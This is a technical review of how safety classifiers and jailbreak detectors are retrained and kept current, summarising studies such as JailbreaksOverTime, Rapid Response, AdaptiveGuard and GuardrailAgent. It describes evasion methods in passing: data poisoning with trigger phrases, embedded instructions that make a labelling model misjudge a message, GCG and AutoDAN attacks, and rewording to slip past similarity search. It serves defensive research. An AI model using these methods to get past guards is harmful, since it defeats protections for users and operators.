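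At its best settings, SUPG-IT reached an average F1 of 0.989 against the larger model's labels. The other algorithm, GAMCAL, takes its labels only from the uncertain band and does better when the budget for calls is small. It adds some randomness to the scores that define the band, but a record that the small model confidently misjudges is still unlikely to enter the band. This seems acceptable for sorting customer reviews, but much less so when people are trying to avoid detection.

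An operator can also concentrate the audit where surprises are likely. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that this biases the labels even before the data changes, and corrects for the bias using the known sampling probabilities. Its method reserves some labels for regular audits and requests a few more for several batches after surprising evidence. The paper reports recovery rates of 64% to 80% within ten batches of a recurring change, with a limit of 100 labels in total. In a test where the change was gradual, raising the limit to 160 labels improved recovery to 94%.

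Large platforms already take random samples to measure how much harmful content people see. Meta has people label samples of what users viewed on Facebook and Instagram. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample, in which risky and widely seen content has a higher chance of selection. Samples like these could also provide training labels for the first stage at little extra cost.

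### Errors copied from the larger model

A random sample doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. In the hate-speech test, GPT-3.5's accuracy and recall imply that it labelled about 24% of the posts as hate speech, while the human annotators labelled about 11%. Roughly three in five of its hate labels were therefore wrong by the annotators' standard, and the small models learned from them.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues at Google, cites a study in which models trained with human feedback to be safe, including GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, labelled too much text as abusive. Models tuned only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little. Each type of model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. Another study in the survey found that a model may judge the same sentence harmful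 or neutral depending on how the prompt is worded.

A small model can still outperform its teacher. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models voted on labels for 48,330 sentences that might show media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels outperformed the individual language models. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Training on many examples can also reduce the effect of random mistakes. Neither voting nor more examples will correct a bias that all three models share, such as treating any mention of a minority group as hostile.

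If human labels exist, developers can compare them with the larger model's:

- *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) drops examples where GPT-5.4's decision contradicts the known answer, and weights the rest by how reliable the teacher's feedback seems.
- *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies full distillation only where the teacher agrees with the reference label, and also trains the small model on the reference labels directly.
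- *DT-Guard* (2026) has another language model, GLM-5.1, relabel public safety datasets, and then uses repeated voting and expert review to check its labels against the originals.

These methods suit datasets that already have reference labels, and live traffic has none. Dropping every disagreement also removes many of the difficult cases that the second stage is there to judge. For live traffic, the operator could instead have people review a random sample of the larger model's verdicts. The sample should include both "harmless" and "harmful" verdicts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which studies AI labels in statistical research, notes that people commonly check only the flagged records and so miss the errors that matter most for its estimates.

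Copied errors are a greater danger in self-training, where a detector retrains on its own labels with no larger model to correct it.

### Poisoned labels and forgotten attacks

Anyone who can send messages to a platform can put examples into its training data. In the worked example with a million messages, the first stage escalated 50,930. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 harmless messages that look suspicious enough to escalate, all containing the same unusual phrase. They make up 0.5% of the traffic but 9% of the stored labels. The second stage correctly labels them harmless, and the retrained first stage may learn to treat messages containing the phrase as harmless. The attacker can then add the phrase to harmful messages.

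Kath and colleagues cite research in which altering 1% of a language model's fine-tuning data was enough to plant a trigger phrase. In this example, 1% is only about 515 messages, though the result may not carry over to a small classifier. Tracing the effect back to particular examples takes a lot of computation. Limiting how many training examples come from one account and removing near-duplicates are easier, though an attacker with many accounts can get around the per-account limit. Uniform random samples are also harder to flood than escalated traffic, because the attacker's share of the sample matches their share of all messages.

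Attackers can also corrupt the labels. A message may contain instructions that cause the large model to label it harmless, and that wrong label then enters the training data. User reports are similarly unreliable as training labels because people can report messages they merely dislike. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) describes a classifier that learns which users give unreliable feedback and ignores their feedback in later rounds.

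Retraining can also make the small model lose its ability to detect older attacks. In a deferral cascade, the first stage blocks the most obvious attacks, so the second stage never labels them. If the operator retrains only on recent escalations, the new training data contains none of these attacks. The usual remedy is to keep older attacks and include some of them in every round of retraining. This conflicts with methods that track change by discounting old labels. One of the estimates tested in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* reduces the weight of past labels by 5% per batch, so a label loses half its influence after about 14 batches. Discounting is sensible for estimating how common an attack is now, but the training data still needs older attacks because they can come back.

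### Testing on labels from the same teacher

The larger model's labels are a poor test of whether retraining has worked, because a small model can score well on them by copying the larger model's mistakes. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared several guard models as possible teachers and chose the best scorer, Llama Guard 3 8B, which had an average F1 of only 0.517 across the categories of harm. A small model that copied this teacher perfectly would score 1.0 on a test set labelled by the teacher, but 0.517 on the real test set. The teacher therefore labelled only the training data.

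Pinterest compares language models and prompts as labellers using a "golden set" of examples that experts chose and labelled, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). A retraining loop also needs a set like this to test the small model, with a separate score for each type of attack so that a gain on new attacks can't hide a loss on old ones.

Pereira recommends testing a moderation pipeline on about 1,000 human-labeled examples, because DoorDash's reviewers started to answer carelessly when they had more. If 2% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 unsafe ones, too few to tell whether a new version has better recall than the old one. The operator would have to include more messages that look risky and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

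## JailbreaksOverTime, a detector retrained on its own labels

In self-training, a detector labels each week's messages itself, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested self-training on ten months of jailbreaks and found it worked as well as having people label every prompt. They also built a second system, active monitoring, to find new kinds of attack that a self-trained detector would keep missing.

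One model with 3 billion parameters makes every decision, and no larger model checks its labels, so the detector is not a cascade. Active monitoring does resemble a cascade, because a filter that takes little compute selects the prompts for a test that takes more.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Measuring how attacks change requires dated examples, but companies can't easily share their users' conversations. Piet and colleagues therefore built a dataset from public sources, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, which the researchers had to relabel by hand.

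The other 3,000 were simulated using data from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers took 76 templates from archived copies of the site. A template is a reusable jailbreak with a blank for the user's request, such as a popular one that tells ChatGPT to act as if it were in "Developer Mode". For each day, they drew ten templates at random. Half of the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, and half favoured templates whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest tricks. Each jailbreak got a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising them.

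The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data, with human labels, and did not retrain it after that. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The data contains about 90 jailbreaks a week, so misses rose from one every five or six weeks to five a week.

### Retraining every week

In the self-training experiment, the current detector labelled all the prompts from each week. The researchers then trained a new version on all the data collected so far, including the first month's human labels, and used it for the following week. Keeping the old data helps keep the detector from forgetting older attacks. For comparison, the researchers retrained another detector every week on the true labels.

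Over the nine months, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector retrained on true labels and the one retrained on its own labels both caught 99.7%. In the last month, the fixed detector's recall fell to 94.5%, while the self-trained detector still caught 99.7%, even when retrained only once a month.

However, self-training needed enough human labels at the start. A self-trained detector that began with only one week of them could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1%, so the next table gives recall at a rate of 0.3%.

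| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Fixed detector | True labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

Self-training did not improve the detector when it started with a week of labels and retrained every two months. When it retrained weekly instead, its recall at a 1% false positive rate was slightly lower than the fixed detector's (97.5% against 98.0%). This difference may be chance, since Piet and colleagues ran these tests only once. In the main experiment, which they ran ten times, the fixed detector's recall had a margin of error of two points.

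JailbreaksOverTime also tested detectors that need less compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, had a recall of 93.5% without retraining, 94.6% when retrained on its own labels and 99.7% when retrained on true labels. For a small classifier on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model, which is much like a probe, the figures were 96.4%, 95.6% and 99.9%. Both detectors could evidently learn the new jailbreaks, but they couldn't label them accurately enough to train themselves well. This is a good argument for having a larger model label the first stage's training data.

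In the other test, the researchers kept only the prompts the detector was least sure about. Retraining on the most uncertain half reduced recall from 99.8% to 97.8%, and retraining on the most uncertain tenth reduced it to 96.8%, both below the fixed detector's 98.0%. A deferral cascade also collects labels for the prompts its detector is least sure about, but it gets them from a larger model. In this test the detector supplied its own labels, which are presumably least reliable where it is uncertain. Piet and colleagues didn't retrain on a random half for comparison, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

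### Why the drift has to be slow

Suppose a detector scores harmless prompts 0 and jailbreaks 10, and flags anything above the halfway point, 5. Over the next three weeks, people reword their jailbreaks, and the jailbreak scores fall to 8, then 6, then 4. A fixed detector misses every jailbreak in the third week. A detector that retrains each week on its own labels for that week's prompts flags the 8s and moves its threshold to 4, then flags the 6s and moves it to 3, so it still flags the 4s. But if the scores had fallen from 10 to 4 in a single week, the detector would have labelled every jailbreak harmless, and retraining on those labels would have reinforced the mistake.

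Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. Let $\rho$ be the furthest that any example has to move in one step, and let $\gamma$ be the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples. If $\rho$ is smaller than $\gamma$, then with plenty of data the loss after one round of self-training is at most

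$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1 - \rho/\gamma} \, L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^*$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. If the examples move by half the margin, the old loss can grow fourfold. As the movement approaches the full margin, the bound goes to infinity and guarantees nothing.

Errors can therefore compound even when each step is small. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case where the loss doubles every two rounds, so that a classifier starting at 0.2% would reach 50% after 18 rounds. Nothing like this happened in about 39 weeks of retraining on jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues also tested self-training on real data, with a result between these two. A classifier trained to tell boys from girls in American school portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on those years and 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly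 on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%, and working through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%.

When Kumar and colleagues slowly increased the share of a new type of image in the data, self-training did not help, because each new image was still just as different from the old ones. Likewise, when a new jailbreak grows from 1% to 50% of attacks over several months, only its share changes gradually, which does not help self-training.

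The changing popularity of templates in JailbreaksOverTime is also a change in shares, so its slow pace alone can't explain why self-training worked there. Self-training more likely worked because new templates resembled old ones. Stock phrases such as "if you have understood" were so common that the researchers used a few to find 223 of the JailbreakHub jailbreaks. Even a detector nine months out of date labelled 94.5% of the final month's jailbreaks correctly, which leaves few wrong labels to learn from.

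The self-trained detector did badly on attacks that didn't resemble its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that were absent from the benchmark, AutoDAN and GCG, which uses strings of nonsense. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. All the prompts contained an openly harmful request, so the detector had evidently learned the wording of the templates rather than what makes a request harmful.

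### Active monitoring

Active monitoring ignores the wording and looks at what a prompt does to a model. It has three steps:

1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the chatbot's response, and the system keeps only the prompts that drew a harmful one.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the reusable jailbreak from the request. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The system combines the jailbreak with ten unrelated harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and gives the results to a small model, Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

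The score counts types of harm instead of harmful answers, which avoids a common false positive. A long, violent role-play may lead Mistral to ignore each new request and write ten versions of the same violent scene, which count as one type. A prompt without a working jailbreak mostly gets refusals, while a strong universal jailbreak should score close to ten.

Like the first stage of a cascade, the first step limits how many prompts reach the later steps. When Piet and colleagues screened the WildChat prompts, the moderation service flagged Mistral's answers to about 1,200 of them, or 6%. At that rate, the third step adds an average of 0.6 answers from a small model for every prompt the chatbot receives. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests more reliably than Mistral would need fewer tests.

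At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response. It missed 18.5% of all attempted jailbreaks, because the filter drops those that drew a harmless response. Most of the dropped attempts matter less, since the user got nothing harmful. Some were working jailbreaks tried with a mild request, and Piet and colleagues expect to catch these when somebody uses them for something worse.

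The self-trained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false positive rate. Active monitoring was therefore much weaker on familiar jailbreaks, but it was several times better on the two unfamiliar attacks.

| Attack | Drew a harmful response | Active monitoring caught | Self-trained detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 74% | 59% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 77% | 40% | 9% |

Most of the remaining misses happened because GPT-4o-mini failed to separate the jailbreak from the request when part of the prompt was gibberish. The 2,800 test prompts contain only 56 distinct attacks, because the researchers generated 24 GCG suffixes and 32 AutoDAN ones and combined each with 50 requests.

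Active monitoring also found some of the ordinary jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed. According to Piet and colleagues, 57% of the detector's misses drew a harmful response, and active monitoring can catch 75% of those. These percentages describe very few cases, because a miss rate of 0.2% is only about seven jailbreaks in nine months. They are consistent with four misses that drew harmful responses, three of which active monitoring caught.

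Combining the two systems automatically raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. In a million messages containing 1,000 jailbreaks, that means one more jailbreak caught and about 1,000 more false alarms. Piet and colleagues sensibly suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who can add confirmed examples to the detector's training data. The system can't stop the first use of an attack anyway, because it runs only after the chatbot has answered.

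Testing a prompt's effect also avoids a weakness of detectors that look for anything unusual. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines one such detector, JailDAM, which learns to reconstruct ordinary harmless inputs and treats any input it reconstructs badly as an attack. JailDAM gave harmless medical images high scores only because its training data contained none. Active monitoring should clear an unfamiliar but harmless input, since it doesn't make a model answer harmful requests. Active monitoring's false alarms occurred because the moderation service reacted to words like "wound" and "abuse", and because Mistral sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak.

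Using a small model as a stand-in has drawbacks too. The test misses jailbreaks that work on the protected chatbot but not on Mistral. Some jailbreaks nearly filled the amount of text Mistral can process, so it wrote little or nothing in reply, and the system counted that as harmless. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a similar fault in reasoning models used as monitors. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid score in 100 attempts because they used all their tokens on reasoning. The surrounding software then filled in a default score. An operator should treat an empty answer as a failed test and run it again.

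### How far the results carry over

The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use each template about 40 times on average. Once the detector correctly labels one use of a template, later versions of the detector train on the template's exact text, and further uses change only the request. The 99.7% recall therefore mostly measures how well the detector recognises templates it has seen before. Recall on each template's first appearance would better measure how well it detects new attacks, but Piet and colleagues don't report it.

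The detector may also have learned to tell the sources apart, since nearly all the jailbreaks come from jailbreak sites and all the harmless prompts from WildChat. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can inflate results. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets, many of them entirely harmful or entirely harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

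There is some evidence that source differences don't explain everything in JailbreaksOverTime. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks hidden in WildChat and relabelled them. A recall of 99.7% allows only about ten misses over the nine months, so the detector must have caught roughly four-fifths of those 54 or more. (The search covered only prompts that drew a harmful answer from Mistral, so WildChat's failed jailbreaks are probably still among the "harmless" prompts.)

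A more serious problem for self-training on live traffic is the base rate. About one in six prompts in the benchmark is a jailbreak. Suppose that only one in a thousand live messages is, and that the detector labels a million of them with the same 99.7% recall and 0.1% false positive rate. It would correctly label 997 jailbreaks and wrongly label 999 harmless messages as jailbreaks. Half of the "jailbreaks" in the next version's training data would then be harmless, whereas in the benchmark hardly any are. The experiment can't show what happens after several months of training on such labels.

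The published recall figures also assume a threshold that gives exactly the stated false positive rate, but operators must choose a threshold before they know the true labels. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may give a different false positive rate on another, and this detector's weekly retraining also changes its scores.

The benchmark also covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that work with many different requests. It leaves out attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks written for one specific request, which active monitoring isn't designed to find either. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could change a jailbreak drastically in one step, or poison the training data with messages that the detector will mislabel,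 and self-training has no larger model to correct those labels.

### Evidence on drift since 2023

The benchmark's jailbreaks date from the first year of ChatGPT's popularity, and later studies have not repeated the experiment on newer traffic. The closest support for slow drift comes from Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They found that jailbreaks in a collection of more than 2 million conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary messages, by measures such as vocabulary and readability. In WildChat, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time.

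This is weak evidence that a detector would keep working. A new template can be as readable as an old one without any of its telltale phrases. Creo and colleagues also define a jailbreak by how toxic the conversation is, so they count plain harmful requests and would miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. And the WildChat conversations are from 2023 and 2024.

Leong tested whether an operator could notice drift without any labels, by comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier sample. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

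$$D = \sup_s \big| F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{earlier}}(s) \big|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. The alarm worked in 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, after an average of about 40 messages with the smaller window. But each run switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones. If a new jailbreak makes up 1% of traffic, it can change $D$ by at most 0.01, while two random samples of 100 scores typically differ by about 0.12. The "temporal" condition inserts public jailbreaks at a chosen point rather than using prompts in the order people wrote them. On more varied harmless traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the alarm.

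A second classifier may be a better check on a detector's own labels. Leong used GCG to make harmful prompts look safe to one classifier, and another classifier that the attack hadn't targeted still flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that fooled the first. An attacker with full access to both classifiers fooled the pair on 11 of 20 prompts.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, address the abrupt change that defeats self-training. Their method keeps examples of each known attack and measures how far a new prompt's activations lie from the typical ones. For known attack $k$ with $n_k$ stored examples, it computes

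$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{stored examples at least as far out as } x\}}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 stored examples lie at least as far out as the new prompt, $p_k$ is 0.05. The evidence against attack $k$ is $-\ln p_k$, which is 3.0 here and averages about 1 for prompts that come from that attack. For each known attack, the method averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages is above a threshold three times in a row. Because the method uses the lowest average, a switch from one known attack to another shouldn't set off a lasting alarm, although the traffic may look new for a few prompts while the last ten include both attacks.

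This version detected 45.8% of unseen attacks, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream. Adding either version to an existing guardrail (MTK or Meta's Prompt Guard 2) caught another 7 to 10% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. However, Qian and colleagues assume a stream of only attacks, from one source at a time. On a public chatbot, the operator would first have to pick out the attack prompts, but a self-trained detector would have labelled most prompts from a truly new attack as harmless.

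## Updating a detector from a few examples of a new attack

Active monitoring or a user complaint may give an operator one confirmed example of a new jailbreak. Blocking that exact prompt achieves little, because the next person to use the trick will change the wording or ask for something else. The operator needs a guard that also blocks the variants, but one example is far too little to train it on.

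### Generating variants of a jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used a language model to write more examples of each new attack. Given one successful jailbreak, the model summarised the strategy and applied it to a different harmful request. After 1,000 such attempts per attack, the researchers mixed the results with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They then reset its threshold so that the system refused harmless prompts at the same rate as before.

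They tried this on six families of attack: prompts that an attacking model refines by trial and error, harmful requests nested inside an innocent-looking task, instructions to relax the rules, very long prompts full of examples, conversations that escalate gradually, and encoded text. Each family also had a variant that the guard never trained on, such as the same attack in a different code.

After one example of each attack, the success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three chatbots. If 500 of 1,000 attempts had worked before, about 2 would still work with prompts of the same kind and about 32 with unseen variants. When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated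 variants.

Some of the generated prompts had lost their harmful content. One kept the wording of the attack but asked for a household device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. If prompts like this stay in the training data with a harmful label, the guard may learn to block the wording regardless of the request. The reported refusal rate on harmless prompts would probably not reveal this problem, because it was measured on prompts from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training data and contains few prompts written like jailbreaks.

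Rapid response also starts only after a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that some slower check recognises the jailbreak after the chatbot has answered. They consider the method most suitable where a single harmful answer does limited damage, and possibly inadequate where one answer could cause a disaster.

### AdaptiveGuard's novelty score

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the noticing as well. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot, and built their guard from GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters. Besides judging whether a prompt is safe, the guard computes how unlike its training data the prompt is:

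$$d(x) = \min_{c} \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the average of the prompt's activations in the second-to-last layer, $\mu_c$ is the mean for safe or unsafe training prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations usually vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference from the mean relative to the usual spread. If one feature usually varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 10, a prompt 5 away from the mean on the first has a distance of 5, and a prompt 5 away on the second has a distance of 0.5. The guard treats a prompt as new if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

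A flagged prompt triggers an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Each update uses one prompt and takes 0.6 seconds.

The detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold should have flagged only 1% of text like the training data. Yang and colleagues then updated the guard with the flagged prompts from one attack at a time and tested it on 50 other prompts from the same attack. The guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, with a range of 2 to 38 across attacks. Encoded prompts and prompts translated into Zulu needed the most updates. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four.

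The updated guard had an F1 score of about 85% on the 954 ordinary prompts, and the score changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the guard caught every new attack but its F1 fell to 80%. That figure is suspicious because 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would also catch every attack and would have an F1 of 80.3% (assuming the usual F1 on harmful items). The 85% is better but not reassuring, because a guard that caught 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless ones would have about the same F1.

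The experiment updated the guard only on known jailbreaks, so it does not show what happens when a flagged prompt is harmless. The guard's training prompts were all under 100 characters, which makes a long jailbreak template easy to spot. A harmless prompt that contains a long email about an invoice, or one written in Zulu, might look just as unusual. AdaptiveGuard's published procedure updates the guard on flagged prompts without checking whether they are harmful. If the guard can learn a new attack from two prompts, it might also start blocking emails after training on two that were wrongly labelled as harmful.

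### Unfamiliar prompts and harmful prompts

A novelty score can also fail by giving a new kind of harm a low score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A guard has the same problem with a harmful request whose wording resembles ordinary traffic.

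*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past the guard of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, between April and June 2026. Two were kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector never flagged them, so AdaptiveGuard never updated, and its F1 scores on them were 19% and 70%. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples.

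Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard makes opposite errors on inputs with new content and inputs in a new form. The table compares the March 2026 version with versions updated for each threat.

| New threat | Recall before | False positive rate before | Recall after | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

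The old guard model missed most of the gambling requests, which used plain language. It caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless role-play. An automatic update that treated unfamiliar prompts as harmful would have made it flag even more of the harmless role-play.

New attacks are also rare at first. If 100 messages in a million use one, and the novelty detector flags all of them along with 1% of everything else, then labelling every flagged message as an attack would make 99% of those labels wrong in the next round of training. The labels therefore have to be based on something other than the novelty score.

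Sangfor's system measures how unusual a conversation is by its average distance from its ten nearest training examples, then keeps the most unusual conversations and groups similar ones together. When a group reaches 30 conversations, security staff judge whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. They also add new jailbreak techniques that they find or hear about from customers. A larger model could make the first judgement more cheaply, as the second stage of a cascade does, but people would still need to check a sample, because the model may misjudge the same unfamiliar prompts that the guard does.

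Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For gambling, the harmless half covers the same subject, such as advice on avoiding the risks, so a guard that blocked every mention of a casino would make errors. The system keeps every example that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new guard on these and the examples from all earlier rounds. Including the earlier examples reduces the forgetting that comes with retraining only on recent attacks. After six rounds, the F1 score on the first new threat was 96.2%, compared with 96.7% just after training on that threat.

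A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples are weak in such languages. The team that reported these results includes Sangfor employees. The system handles single exchanges, not longer conversations.

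### GuardrailAgent's knowledge bases

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. Its guard consists of prompted language models that search knowledge bases. One holds about 2,400 known jailbreaks, another holds summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods, and a third holds about 900 answers that chatbots gave to successful jailbreaks.

An input agent compares each prompt with the known jailbreaks and blocks it if the closest three are similar enough. Otherwise it checks the prompt against the summarised methods. If the prompt passes, an output agent compares the chatbot's answer with the stored answers. When the output agent catches a jailbreak, the system adds the prompt to the known jailbreaks so that the input agent can match similar prompts from then on.

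With the chatbot ChatGLM3-6B, the input agent detected 93.1% of more than 1,400 jailbreaks, and the two agents together detected 93.9%. The knowledge bases already covered several of the attack methods in the test, so these rates don't measure how well the system detects unfamiliar attacks. The whole system had an F1 score of 0.958. This is a weighted average over jailbreaks and benign queries, although Chang and colleagues describe it in one place as a score on benign queries.

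The false positive rate on 1,000 benign prompts was 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. If one message in a thousand were a jailbreak, a rate of 1.6% would produce about 17 false alarms for every jailbreak caught.

To test the output agent's feedback alone, the researchers emptied the input agent's knowledge bases and ran the system on a stream of jailbreaks. No person confirmed the feedback. The average detection rate on the input side rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 adversarial prompts. The system needed only a few examples to detect attacks built on fixed templates, but attacks that another model rewrites for each request remained much harder to detect. The stream contained no harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show how often the output agent would add one to the knowledge base by mistake.

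The output agent also limits what the system can learn, because only the missed attacks it catches are added to the knowledge base. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, the input agent missed 13.7% even with a full knowledge base, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the input agent would miss 137 and only 22 of those would enter the knowledge base, so the feedback leaves out most of the examples the system needs. The feedback works much better when the knowledge base is empty, because the input agent then misses many easy attacks.

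### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Adding an entry to a knowledge base takes effect at once, while Sangfor's updates take most of a day. AdaptiveGuard shows that fine-tuning can also be fast if it skips generating variants and checking labels. But retrieval can be slower in everyday use. GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 more to check an answer, while AdaptiveGuard takes a hundredth of a second. GuardrailAgent's two checks together cost about $9,000 per million messages, mostly for calls to language models, so a simple similarity search, like TikTok's comparison of uploads with seed videos, would cost far less.

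Fine-tuning seems to cover unseen variants better than retrieval does. Peng and colleagues compared it with a form of retrieval on the same attacks, using the same generated examples. For each new prompt, the retrieval version found the five most similar jailbreaks and showed them to the guard model. Fine-tuning reduced attack success more on both the observed attacks and the unseen variants. Text-matching rules worked well on the observed attacks but did worse than retrieval on the variants.

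A retrieval system also has to find the right examples. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) tests whether a search can still find examples of the right attack when the store also holds 50,000 ordinary harmful prompts.

Attackers can try to evade a similarity search by rewording their prompts. Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words with synonyms until a jailbreak no longer matched the stored ones closely enough, which worked for 16.1% of 1,440 prompts. The check against summarised methods caught most of these, and only 3.3% got past the input agent. However, they designed the rewording only to defeat the similarity search, so an attacker who tested prompts against the whole system might do better.

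Both approaches raise false alarms if the examples are bad, but with retrieval the cause is easier to find. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled an entry in the knowledge base. The entry came from a public collection of jailbreaks but appears to be an ordinary travel-planning prompt. Deleting it should stop the false alarm. A fine-tuned guard that had learned the same mistake would not show which example caused it, so the operator might have to search thousands of training examples.

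Retrieval also makes an update easier to undo, because the operator can remove one entry and keep the rest. With a trained guard, the operator can discard the LoRA weights or return to the previous version, as Sangfor can after a bad round, but this also discards anything useful from the same update. Removing the influence of a single example requires training the guard again without it.

An operator can add a confirmed jailbreak to a store of known attacks within minutes and use the store to catch close copies while fine-tuning a guard model to cover more variants. In a cascade, a match in the store can escalate a message to the second stage instead of blocking it. A bad entry then adds some computation, but the second stage can still clear a harmless message that matches it, such as a traveller's itinerary.
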